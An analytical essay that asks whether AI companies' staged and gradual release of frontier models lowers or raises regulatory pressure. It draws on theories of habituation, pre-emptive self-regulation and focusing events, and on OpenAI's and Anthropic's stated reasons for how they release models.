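# Staged release of frontier AI models: does it reduce regulatory pressure, and is release timing a strategy?

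## What staged release is, and what the dispute is about

AI companies often release their most capable models in steps, either to a few partners first or as a long series of small upgrades. Some observers think this holds off regulation by keeping the public and governments calm, and some of them suspect that the companies intend this. Others see staged release as a safety practice that lets a company find faults while few people have the model and gives everyone else time to adapt.

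The dispute is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A frontier model from 2019 is far from the frontier now. The term is used mostly in Britain and the United States. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that the EU's AI Act instead uses the term "general-purpose AI models", and presumes that those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose a "systemic risk". The US executive order of 2 June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier model", which it defines by cyber capability.

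### Three practices under one name

"Staged release" is the umbrella term for making a model available in steps, and people use it for at least three different things.

A company can publish smaller versions of a model before larger ones, as OpenAI did in 2019 with the four sizes of its language model GPT-2. It can also give the full model to chosen partners or vetted users first, which is a restricted release. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software. The third practice is to ship many small upgrades, such as the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" when the aim is for the company and society to learn from each gradually more capable model. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 375 releases of language models, not only frontier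 ones, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or about one every eight days.

OpenAI has treated some of these as competing approaches. In a 2025 statement, which *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes, the company attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. It presented iterative deployment as the replacement, reasoning that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

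Upgrades divide progress into small steps, whereas a restricted release can make the step the public eventually sees larger, because the public keeps using the old model while partners use the new one. Even without the restriction, Mythos Preview would not have been a small step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as a larger jump in capabilities than most of the company's earlier releases. The claim that small steps make people complacent, whether or not it is right, therefore applies to upgrades and not to a model that a company announces and then withholds.

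### From weights to access

When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, it was releasing weights, the files that let anyone with the right hardware run a model. By 2024, most discussion of staged release concerned models that stay on the company's own servers, which customers reach through an API that takes requests from their own software. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Staged release*, complained that the term had no precise definition in this new setting. It roughly meant releasing narrowly at first and using that period to notice and fix problems. A company could start with a weaker version, a small number of users, or the full model with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data).

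Gipiškis and colleagues, in a catalogue of safety measures for people who write technical standards, list the two meanings separately. In their "staged release of model weights", the developer first offers access through an API, looks for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. In their "gradual or incremental" release of access, the developer keeps the weights, starts with a few customers and adds more over time. It can update or shut down every copy if something goes wrong. A company can reverse this kind of release at any stage but cannot take back published weights, so gradual access is a much easier promise to make.

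The usual classification of these options comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sorts the publicised systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The system in steps over a set period | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple input and output through the developer's own interface | ChatGPT |
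| Cloud or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning, with tracking and limits on use | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component (the training data may be missing) | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, with documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Further down the table, developers have less control over misuse, and outside research gets easier. Solaiman treats gating, the choice between releasing a model to selected users or to the general public, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access.

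The second row differs from the other five, which describe how much access people have, because staging describes a move between those levels over time. That move can go wrong. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release. The Chinese company Moonshot had a smoother release with Kimi K3, opening hosted access on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which recommends recording four dates for every model: announcement, hosted access, weights, and when a given kind of user can actually run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and publishing the weights of such a large model also breaks a pattern that Solaiman saw in 2023, when developers mostly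 kept their largest language models towards the closed end.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still uses the scale as its starting point, but fairly criticizes it for covering only decisions a developer makes about its own interface. The assumption that developers make these decisions was safe in 2023, but it held less well by June 2026, when the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

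### Models in use before release

Even at the most closed end of the release range, a company can use its own model internally, which is called internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively" and include any model used in-house for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can use it too. The wider definition seems better, since a company keeps using a model internally after it goes on sale.

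A company may use a model internally long before releasing it to the public. Stix and colleagues report that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the partners did.

Part of the reason is that a model for the public needs content filters, limits on use and training to refuse harmful requests, which take time to build and test. Employees can do without much of this, so a model becomes useful inside the company well before it is ready to sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies use for research.

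The other reasons are strategic. Researchers are the scarcest workers at an AI company, and a model that does some of their work may be worth more in-house than on the market. Stix and colleagues add that a company in a winner-takes-all race has little reason to let rivals use its best system. They expect some future models to be used only inside the company, though they acknowledge that public evidence on internal use is thin.

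Outsiders mostly can't check how a company uses a model internally. A public release produces user reports, press coverage, independent tests and scrutiny by competitors, and Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these. Most legal duties also apply only to external release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would be enforceable only once a company releases a system externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, do cover internal use by requiring quarterly summaries of its risks. But they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and neither provides for independent verification.

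This bears on the dispute in a way that people on both sides tend to skip. Public release dates are a poor record of when a capability came into existence, and what the public and most legislators react to is the release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) argues that holding a model back, even for good safety reasons, widens the distance between what the company has and what society knows about, and that a release to selected partners recovers only a little of the lost awareness. If that is right, then restricted release could lower the pressure for regulation without anybody being soothed. People would just have less to react to. (The note's author is openly unsure whether the costs of delay outweigh the benefits.)

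### What counts as regulatory pressure

Regulatory pressure is the push towards binding rules. Nobody can measure it directly, but it leaves signs:

- Opinion surveys, above all the share of people who want rules or a slower pace, and how high they rank AI among other issues.
- Hearings and other official attention, such as inquiries and summits.
- Bills, whether or not they pass. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law; as of January 2026 the federal bill had got no further than its introduction.
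- Orders from the executive. The order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer covered models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Ten days later an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported.
- Informal demands, where officials ask and a company complies. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.6 announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

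These signs need not move together. Most people surveyed may favor regulation for years while the legislature considers no bills. Informal demands are hard to score because they may be a step towards a law or a substitute for one. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes companies facing threats of export controls, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that were sometimes at odds with each other. That is heavy pressure, but a count of new statutes would miss it. The same White House had meanwhile been trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules. So a claim that pressure rose or fell is of little use unless it specifies the sign, the government and the period.

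### Effect, intent and safety value

Three separate questions run through the dispute, and arguments about it often answer one with evidence for another.

The dispute involves three questions, each needing different evidence. Whether staging reduces regulatory pressure is hard to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the company released the same model all at once. Evidence of what the companies intend would come from their statements, their internal documents if any come out, and choices that make sense only under one motive. Evidence of whether staging makes releases safer consists of faults found and attacks prevented. On safety, for example, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a contest between attackers and defenders, in which an early release to defenders leaves the attackers one generation of AI models behind. Welfare in this contest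 depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on how capable the AI models are. The calculation includes neither legislators nor the company's reasons for staging.

An invented case shows that a staged release's safety benefit, its effect on regulatory pressure and the motive behind it are separate matters. Suppose a company finds that its new model is very good at breaking into computers. Without thinking about politics, it lends the model to software firms for three months so that they can repair their products. The repairs work, and a committee that might have called a hearing has no reason to. The release was safer and also lowered the pressure, though the company didn't intend the second effect. Now suppose the company takes the same steps to look responsible and head off a bill. The safety benefit is the same, but legislators may well hear only that a private firm has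 built something too dangerous to sell, become alarmed and start drafting legislation.

Real cases follow the same pattern, but their causes are less certain. Anthropic gave the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview as its main reason for restricting the model, and said its own safety policy did not require the restriction. Eight weeks later, despite the restricted release, the president signed the executive order under pressure over what the newest models could do, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*. The dates alone don't show whether the restriction added to the alarm or whether the abilities would have caused it under any release plan.

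OpenAI's GPT-5 release in 2025 may have had the opposite effect. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch* argues that the disappointing release left policymakers with a false sense of security. If so, the calming effect was unintended, since companies do not botch launches on purpose. The essay still recommends iterative deployment, at least at the capability levels of the time.

The effects of a release are an especially poor guide to a company's intent, because a rival theory predicts the opposite behaviour. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the big AI companies protect themselves from regulation by flooding public debate with possible future dangers. On that view, a company that wants to avoid rules should sound the alarm, whereas the view discussed here implies that it should keep everyone calm. A critic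 who can use either theory can interpret any release as a manoeuvre, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of motive that does not depend on how the release turned out.

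## Theory: why staging could lower regulatory pressure, and why it could raise it

A critic can find a motive to fit almost any release after the fact, so it helps to work out beforehand how staging could change regulatory pressure and what outsiders would see in each case. Staging could lower the pressure in at least four ways. People could get used to AI in small steps. Companies could voluntarily do part of what a law would require, which weakens the case for the law. They could build up users who would fight restrictions. They could also keep each step below the size that triggers a rule.

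Staging could also raise the pressure. Restricting a model suggests to the public that it may be dangerous, early releases give officials experience to act on, and officials can use a voluntary scheme as the draft of a compulsory one. Most of the research behind these ideas is about other subjects, such as toxic chemicals, taxi apps, oil spills and animal reflexes, so it gives reasons to expect an effect more than evidence of one.

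### Habituation

Habituation means getting used to something through repeated small changes, so that each new one draws less reaction. Biologists study a basic form of it even in plants, where the response to a repeated stimulus fades. *Learning in Plants*, an article about the touch-sensitive *Mimosa pudica*, lists its main features. The response fades faster when the stimulus is weak or repeats quickly, and the fading carries over to similar stimuli. A long pause or a strong new stimulus restores the response.

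If the public behaves like this, frequent small upgrades should cause less and less alarm, and one company's upgrades should also reduce alarm about another's. A long gap between releases, or one very large jump, would restore much of the alarm.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the speed at which people adjust. Suppose capability rises by 12 units in a year, and alarm sounds whenever it stands more than 5 units above what people are used to. One jump of 12 sets off the alarm. Now suppose the company instead makes twelve monthly releases of 1 unit each, and that each month people get used to a share *a* of the gap. The gap just after each release is then:

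gap now = (1 − a) × previous gap + 1

| Month | Capability | Gap if a = 0.25 | Gap if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

The gap rises towards 1/a but never reaches it. At a = 0.25 the limit is 4, so the alarm never sounds, however long the monthly releases continue. At a = 0.1 the limit is 10, and the gap passes 5 in month 7. If the releases never end, the alarm eventually sounds only when a is below 0.2.

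The frequency of releases also matters. Even if people adjust at the faster rate (a = 0.25), four quarterly releases of 3 units push the gap just past the alarm threshold of 5 at the fourth release. With monthly releases, the gap passes the threshold in month 4 if progress doubles to 2 units a month. So a release schedule that avoids alarm at one pace of progress can fail to do so at a faster one.

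All of this assumes that people judge a new model against what they are used to. If officials react to the absolute level of capability, say 8 units, staging only changes when they become alarmed. If the company could have released all 12 units in month 1, monthly steps delay the alarm until month 8. If it develops the capability over the year, the alternative to monthly steps is one big release in month 12, so the steps alarm officials four months sooner. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows the real value of *a*, and capability and alarm have no common scale.

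Research on habituation also supports the theory less than the familiar story of the slowly heated frog does. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* quotes a standard finding that very intense stimuli may produce no noticeable decline in response, which fits the idea that only small steps calm people. But the article also simulates four presentations of either a weak or a strong stimulus, followed by a medium one in a later session. The weak stimulus produced more decline within the first session, but the strong one produced more decline that lasted into the second. If AI releases work in a similar way, a big shock that turns out to be harmless could leave people calmer in the long run than a series of small steps.

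Repetition can also make animals more fearful. Götz and Janik (2011), in *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation*, found that animals repeatedly startled by a sound became more likely to avoid it and learned to fear it. A sound must start suddenly to trigger the startle reflex, and a similarly intense sound that builds more slowly causes only a defensive heart response. Gradual upgrades seem more like the slower sound, while a string of dramatic announcements seems more like the sudden one.

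Findings about reflexes may not apply to legislatures, though. Officials have staff who can compare this year's model with one from two years ago, and only experiments on people can show whether the public adjusts this way.

### Pre-emptive self-regulation

Companies can weaken the case for a law by voluntarily doing some of what it would require. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this, in which politics is something like a market that consumers must spend resources to enter. Firms can keep consumers out by adopting voluntary restraints. In the standard theory of market entry, an established firm deters a newcomer by making entry less rewarding. In this model, the restraints raise consumers' welfare whether or not they enter politics, but leave them with less to gain from entering.

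The evidence for the model comes from releases of toxic chemicals. Firms released less when the threat of regulation grew. Maxwell and colleagues measured that threat by membership of conservation groups. The result supports the claim that a threat of regulation makes companies restrain themselves, but it does not show that their restraint prevents regulation. That second claim has some experimental support. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek strict environmental rules.

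As an invented example, suppose a law is worth 10 to campaigners, pressing for it uses resources worth 3 to them, and they have a 50% chance of getting it. If companies already do something worth *v* to the campaigners voluntarily, the law would add only 10 − *v*. The campaigners won't campaign once 0.5 × (10 − *v*) is below 3, which happens when *v* exceeds 4. So the companies can head off a law worth 10 with voluntary measures worth a little over 4.

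The campaigners gain from the voluntary measures. They get a little over 4 without having to campaign, whereas without the measures they would have fought for the law and could have expected 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. People who would have benefited from the law without campaigning for it are worse off, because they get a little over 4 instead of an expected 5. This is one reason why people can agree that pre-emption happens but disagree about whether it is bad.

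Restricting an AI model differs from cutting pollution because people can learn about the danger from the restriction itself. Suppose the campaigners conclude from it that the law is worth 20. They will now campaign unless 0.5 × (20 − v) is below 3, so v must exceed 14. A restriction worth 5 would have been enough to prevent a campaign under their earlier beliefs, but is now far too little. The same restriction can therefore prevent a campaign or start one, depending on what people already believed. Like the habituation example, this is an illustration, not an estimate.

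A restricted release is also temporary. A factory that installs a filter usually keeps it, but a company may limit a model to its partners for only weeks or months. Campaigners who look ahead should place little value on a restriction that will soon end. A standing promise to restrict every model above some level of danger ought to deter them more, if they believe it.

### Users who would resist restrictions

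A company with many users can turn to them for political help. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. They operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban", and mobilise their users when regulators act.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the ride-hailing company Uber as their main example. Uber at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, which produced a large group of people who would complain if a city took the service away. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on the company in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Riders who pressed it saw a 25-minute wait and then a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

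Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating in the state. The company sent its riders the contact details of the official involved and hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

Barry and Pollman note that this tactic works only if the public likes a company enough to fight for it, and that Uber lost some of its battles. But a company doesn't always need a formal change in the law, because a credible promise from the authorities not to enforce a rule gives it what it wanted.

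In AI, this theory applies to public upgrades. A restricted release reaches few people, so it creates little popular support, although a bank or a software firm that depends on the model could be a powerful ally. The mechanism doesn't strictly need staging, because one wide launch also builds a user base, and does so faster. But if no single release alarms officials, small steps could give the company more time to gather users before anyone proposes a rule.

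This mechanism is also hard to combine with habituation. Companies have traditionally influenced policy through quiet access to officials, but Uber made its disputes as public as possible. A company that wants people to stop noticing its releases would not normally want to draw every user's attention to AI regulation. It could use the two approaches in sequence, staying quiet while its user base grows and campaigning publicly once a bill appears.

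### Staying below a threshold

Companies can also accept the law as it is and change their behaviour slightly to avoid falling under it. According to one reader's notes on Pollman and Barry's article, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, these "regulatory arbitrageurs" differ from companies that set out to change the law. Staging would help an arbitrageur wherever a rule applies only to steps above a certain size.

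Whether small steps avoid a rule depends on what the rule compares. A rule might require a safety review whenever a model is more than 2 units better than the previous release. Twelve monthly releases, each 1 unit better than the last, would never trigger it. If the rule instead compared each model with the last one reviewed, the same releases would trigger it in months 3, 6, 9 and 12. A limit on the total, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, is even harder to avoid this way, because small steps only delay crossing it.

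There may also be informal thresholds. Journalists and legislators could pay more attention to a new model generation than to an update numbered as a decimal, such as 4.1. If so, a company could lower the pressure for new rules by giving a large improvement a decimal number. Avoiding a threshold in an existing rule mainly reduces how often that rule applies. It lowers the pressure for new rules only if the reviews it avoids would have led officials to ask for more.

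### A restriction as a focusing event

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why governments take up some problems and not others, and it suggests that a restricted release could raise regulatory pressure. John Kingdon, who set out the theory in a 1984 book, argued that three streams have to meet for a government to take up a problem: a problem that has policymakers' attention, a policy available as a solution, and a favourable political mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the window in which the streams meet is often brief.

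Statistics and reports about a problem are often not enough to open the policy window. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote Kingdon's remark that problems "need a little push". Kingdon called this push a focusing event, which can be a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test. His book *After Disaster* examined the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm, or reveals possible future harm, concentrated on some area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

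A series of monthly upgrades meets almost none of this definition's criteria. An announcement that a company has built a model too dangerous for general release fits much better. It is sudden and, at least at first, rare. It points to a possible harm for an identifiable group, such as everyone who runs the vulnerable software, and it reaches the press and the legislature at the same time unless the company has briefed officials beforehand. The definition includes potential harm, so the announcement can qualify even if the model hasn't hurt anyone yet.

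Even so, a restricted release may lead to nothing. Birkland uses the word "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get, and many disasters change very little. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings in the United States, which attract great attention but don't often change policy. They don't because the issue is bitterly divided and people fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. A restricted release could have either result, depending on how partisan AI policy is at the time and whether someone has a bill ready.

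According to the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. On that view, the first restricted release might do little to open a window and the third or fourth might do much more, whereas habituation would make later releases matter less.

Releasing models in small steps may not prevent a sudden rise in political attention either. Epidemics usually reach the political agenda through indicators, such as case counts, that build over time. But when the indicators rise quickly, as they did with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, the effect can resemble that of a sudden disaster. DeLeo and colleagues also found that COVID-19 strongly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media without meeting the classic definition of a focusing event. Fast-rising test scores across a series of minor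 AI upgrades could conceivably draw attention in the same way.

### Early experience

Staged release lets officials examine weaker models before the most capable ones arrive. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders can in principle notice progress in a publicly available system by using it. An official who has watched a weaker model in use for a year has had time to prepare and may have real incidents to cite in support of a rule.

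Economists have studied a related question: how fast society should adopt a technology while still learning about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual and convex, meaning slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. They also find that unregulated companies adopt at the wrong rate when they don't bear all the social costs.

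Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best speed of AI adoption depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world use, waiting until they understand every harm makes less sense, because they need some adoption to find the harms. The case for earlier adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. By this reasoning, access through a company's own servers is a better way to learn than publishing the weights, because the company can withdraw access.

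These papers are about what would be best for society, and their conclusions apply to regulatory pressure only if officials act on what they learn. If several models in a row cause little trouble, officials could reasonably conclude that the next one needs no new rule, though they could be wrong if the danger appears only at higher capability. So early experience raises the pressure when it uncovers serious faults, and may lower it otherwise.

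In a restricted release, the partners gain most of the experience with the model. Officials learn about it second-hand unless they have access themselves or the partners report to them.

### From voluntary scheme to law

Voluntary measures can make a later law easier to write. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines commitments the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. It notes that voluntary measures let companies test different ways of meeting a commitment and take a consistent approach across countries with different legal systems.

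A legislature can use the results of that trial. By the time it drafts a bill, companies have worked out procedures and have some idea of the cost, and those already following the procedures will find it hard to call them unworkable. Some may even want a law, so that competitors bear the same costs. The voluntary review in the US executive order of June 2026 could become a template for such a law, since it already defines the models it covers and sets a time limit.

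The same scheme could also prevent a law, as the model of Maxwell and colleagues implies. Which happens probably depends on whether every important company joins and whether companies keep their promises. In the environmental experiments, the dampening effect was strongest when a whole industry took part. If some companies stay out, supporters of a law can point to the gap, and the companies that joined have a reason to support it too. If a company breaks its commitment, campaigners gain one of the best arguments for a compulsory rule.

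### What each mechanism predicts

Each mechanism should leave different traces.

| Mechanism | What one would observe if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Reactions shrink over a series of similar steps, then return after a long pause or a large jump | Reactions follow the level of capability, whatever the size of the steps |
| Pre-emptive self-regulation | Campaigners and officials give companies' restraint as a reason to wait | Campaigners know about the restraint and press just as hard |
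| Users who resist | Users or business customers oppose a bill, and their numbers sway legislators | Regular users want rules as much as everyone else, or legislators ignore them |
| Steps below a threshold | Releases cluster just under a limit, and shift when the limit shifts | Companies cross limits without changing the size or timing of releases |
| Restriction as a focusing event | Hearings, bills or orders follow soon after, and officials mention the restriction | An equally capable model on open release gets the same response |
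| Early experience | New rules address faults that people found in earlier models | Officials ignore those faults, or find the experience reassuring |
| Voluntary scheme as template | Laws copy the definitions, procedures or time limits of the scheme | The scheme runs for years with no law, or the law owes nothing to it |

Repeated restricted releases offer an unusually clear way to test whether habituation weakens the reaction each time or accumulated experience strengthens it. The comparison works only if the models are similarly dangerous, which is unlikely when capability is rising quickly.

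Legislative inaction after a restricted release is much harder to interpret. It could mean that officials think the company has done enough, that they have become used to such announcements, or that they know too little about the model to be worried. Officials' stated reasons would help distinguish these explanations, as would surveys of whether people had heard of the restriction. If an order follows a release, the timing is also only weak evidence that the release increased pressure, since officials may have been planning the order beforehand.

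Few of these observations would show what companies intend. Releases that repeatedly stop just short of a legal limit would be better evidence of intent. So would restraint that appears when a bill is close to passing and disappears after it fails, particularly if the danger from the models has not changed.

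## What the companies say about their reasons, and how far to believe them

A company's explanation of its release policy is weak evidence of its motive if a company with a different motive would have said the same thing, and any AI company would say that it cares about safety. A statement is stronger evidence when critics can later hold it against the company, or when it gives an unflattering reason. Lobbying is usually stronger still, because it shows what a company wants when an actual rule is at stake.

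Most of the argument about motive concerns OpenAI, which has defended iterative deployment in public since at least 2023.

### Stated reasons

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for a gradual rather than sudden transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It said this would give people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place", which is the opposite of the motive critics suspect. The company also wanted independent audits before releases, and said it would change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms came to outweigh the benefits.

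Critics later held OpenAI's calls for regulation against it, which is some reason to take the calls seriously. But the company named no law, and no date or capability level by which regulation should exist, so it would be hard to show that it had broken its word.

In April 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was easy to create a continuum of slightly better AIs, for instance by releasing successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) from one training run (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He saw this as a safety opportunity, very unlike OpenAI's earlier habit of infrequent major upgrades. If he was right, companies can partly choose how large each upgrade is. A company could turn one long training run into a single dramatic release or six modest ones.

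Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has for years given much the same reason for gradual release. In an early interview about ChatGPT (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*), he said it was better to start the social changes while the stakes were low than to surprise people later with what the whole industry would have. In May 2023 he told a Senate hearing that a government agency should license the most powerful systems. He explained his case for gradual release most fully in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), where he said, "AI and surprise don't go together." He said he wanted the world to pay attention to the progress and think about governance before it had to decide in a rush.

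His host replied that the releases still felt like leaps. Altman took this as a sign that OpenAI was missing its own target, and wondered aloud whether it should release GPT-5 differently. He told students much the same that year, according to Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024). He said major updates every couple of years would probably have to give way to smaller steps, which would also help everyone involved negotiate the rules.

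OpenAI has been open about wanting to smooth out its releases, but people disagree about the purpose. Altman says that people notice each small step and start preparing, while critics say that people stop noticing. A company with either aim would want to avoid shocks, so Altman's remark about surprise does little to show which explanation is right.

The launch of ChatGPT fits neither account very well. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman says that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022 and that OpenAI expected it to change the world. He says the company released ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5 at the end of November, mainly to get its servers and software working at scale before GPT-4 arrived. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test the product and called the launch a low-key research preview. Brockman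 admits that he didn't foresee how much people would love it. He was recalling these events almost four years later, but his account is believable because it makes OpenAI look neither far-sighted nor cunning. It also suggests that some releases have ordinary engineering reasons that neither the company's essays nor its critics mention.

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities. That reason is narrower than the claim that society needs time to adapt, and outsiders can test it more easily. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction, so the company was free to sell the model widely and presumably gave up some revenue by not doing so, although a restriction can also bring publicity and goodwill from officials. Brockman, speaking as a competitor, has criticised the instinct to restrict access tightly, arguing that defenders lost time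 they could have used to repair their systems.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI has changed its account of its own history. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the company's early caution to an outdated belief in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, publicly objected to this explanation (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

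Brundage said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he already considered iterative deployment. He was more worried that OpenAI's new story, by treating past caution as a mistake, would justify continuing to release models unless people with safety concerns produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

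Altman later gave up part of the 2025 account. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the worry over GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, so he now treated the two as one continuous development, much as Brundage had. But he still called the worry "misplaced", which was the part of the 2025 account that Brundage thought dangerous.

OpenAI's explanation also no longer mentions regulation. In 2023 the company listed time to regulate among the benefits of going slowly. Its 2025 passage on iterative deployment lists learning about safety and misuse, giving society time to adapt, and spreading the benefits of AI. Altman's 2026 explanation is that society must understand and integrate each level of capability. Both later documents mention government elsewhere, so the omission may only be a change of emphasis. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that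 campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 approach was part of a broader push to minimise government oversight. That is an outsider's interpretation. Brundage, who knew the company from inside, only asked what OpenAI hoped to achieve by belittling caution, and left the question open.

### Were the small upgrades meant to keep people calm?

By mid-2024, OpenAI had gone more than a year without releasing GPT-5 and had instead made a series of modest improvements to GPT-4. Some observers began to suspect a political motive. They reasoned that a single jump to GPT-5, as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, might have made people reassess where AI was going, while small upgrades gave them no obvious occasion to do so.

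One elaboration borrowed from air combat, where a pilot has to observe, orient, decide and act, and can win by moving so that the opponent never gets oriented. Frequent small releases might keep the public from getting oriented in the same way, whether or not anyone planned it. The people who raised the idea were tentative about it and offered no document in support. They also offered, or soon heard, four less sinister explanations.

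The simplest explanation is that OpenAI meant what it said. It was already giving the same reason before anyone voiced suspicions about its motives, so it did not invent the reason as a reply. But "society needs time to adapt" would also be a very good reason to give if OpenAI wanted to hide another motive.

Companies may also release models in small steps because progress comes in small steps, and software companies normally ship improvements as they have them. Altman told Fridman that progress felt "pretty continuous" from inside. This probably explains a good deal, but Brockman's point about checkpoints suggests it isn't the full explanation, since a company that can get many releases out of one training run is to some extent choosing how often to release.

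Competition could produce the same release pattern even if companies gave no thought to regulators. If a rival improves its model in March, a company that waits until December for a single large release will lose customers. This seems the strongest of the alternative explanations, because the motive is ordinary and constant. Evidence of a separate political motive would be a release decision that lost the company customers and helped it only with legislators. The observers who voiced the suspicion in 2024 did not point to such a decision.

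The last explanation was that larger training runs had stopped yielding much better models, so OpenAI had nothing dramatic to release. One participant in the discussion wanted to wait for models trained with more than 30 times GPT-4's effective computing power before drawing conclusions. GPT-5's disappointing launch in 2025 seemed to support the explanation, but two models from 2026 count against it. Mythos Preview was a large improvement, and in September OpenAI announced Astra, its first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the computing) and the first it placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI may still have had trouble producing a much better model in 2024, which would explain that year's small upgrades, but any such slowdown did not last.

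Sceptics could also question OpenAI's defenders, who sometimes claim that it released models early to alert the public and bring about regulation. OpenAI has come close to saying this, but it has talked about giving policymakers time to regulate, which is different from trying to make voters demand regulation. Brockman's account also suggests that ChatGPT, the release that did most to alert the public, had that effect by accident.

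### What the companies lobbied for

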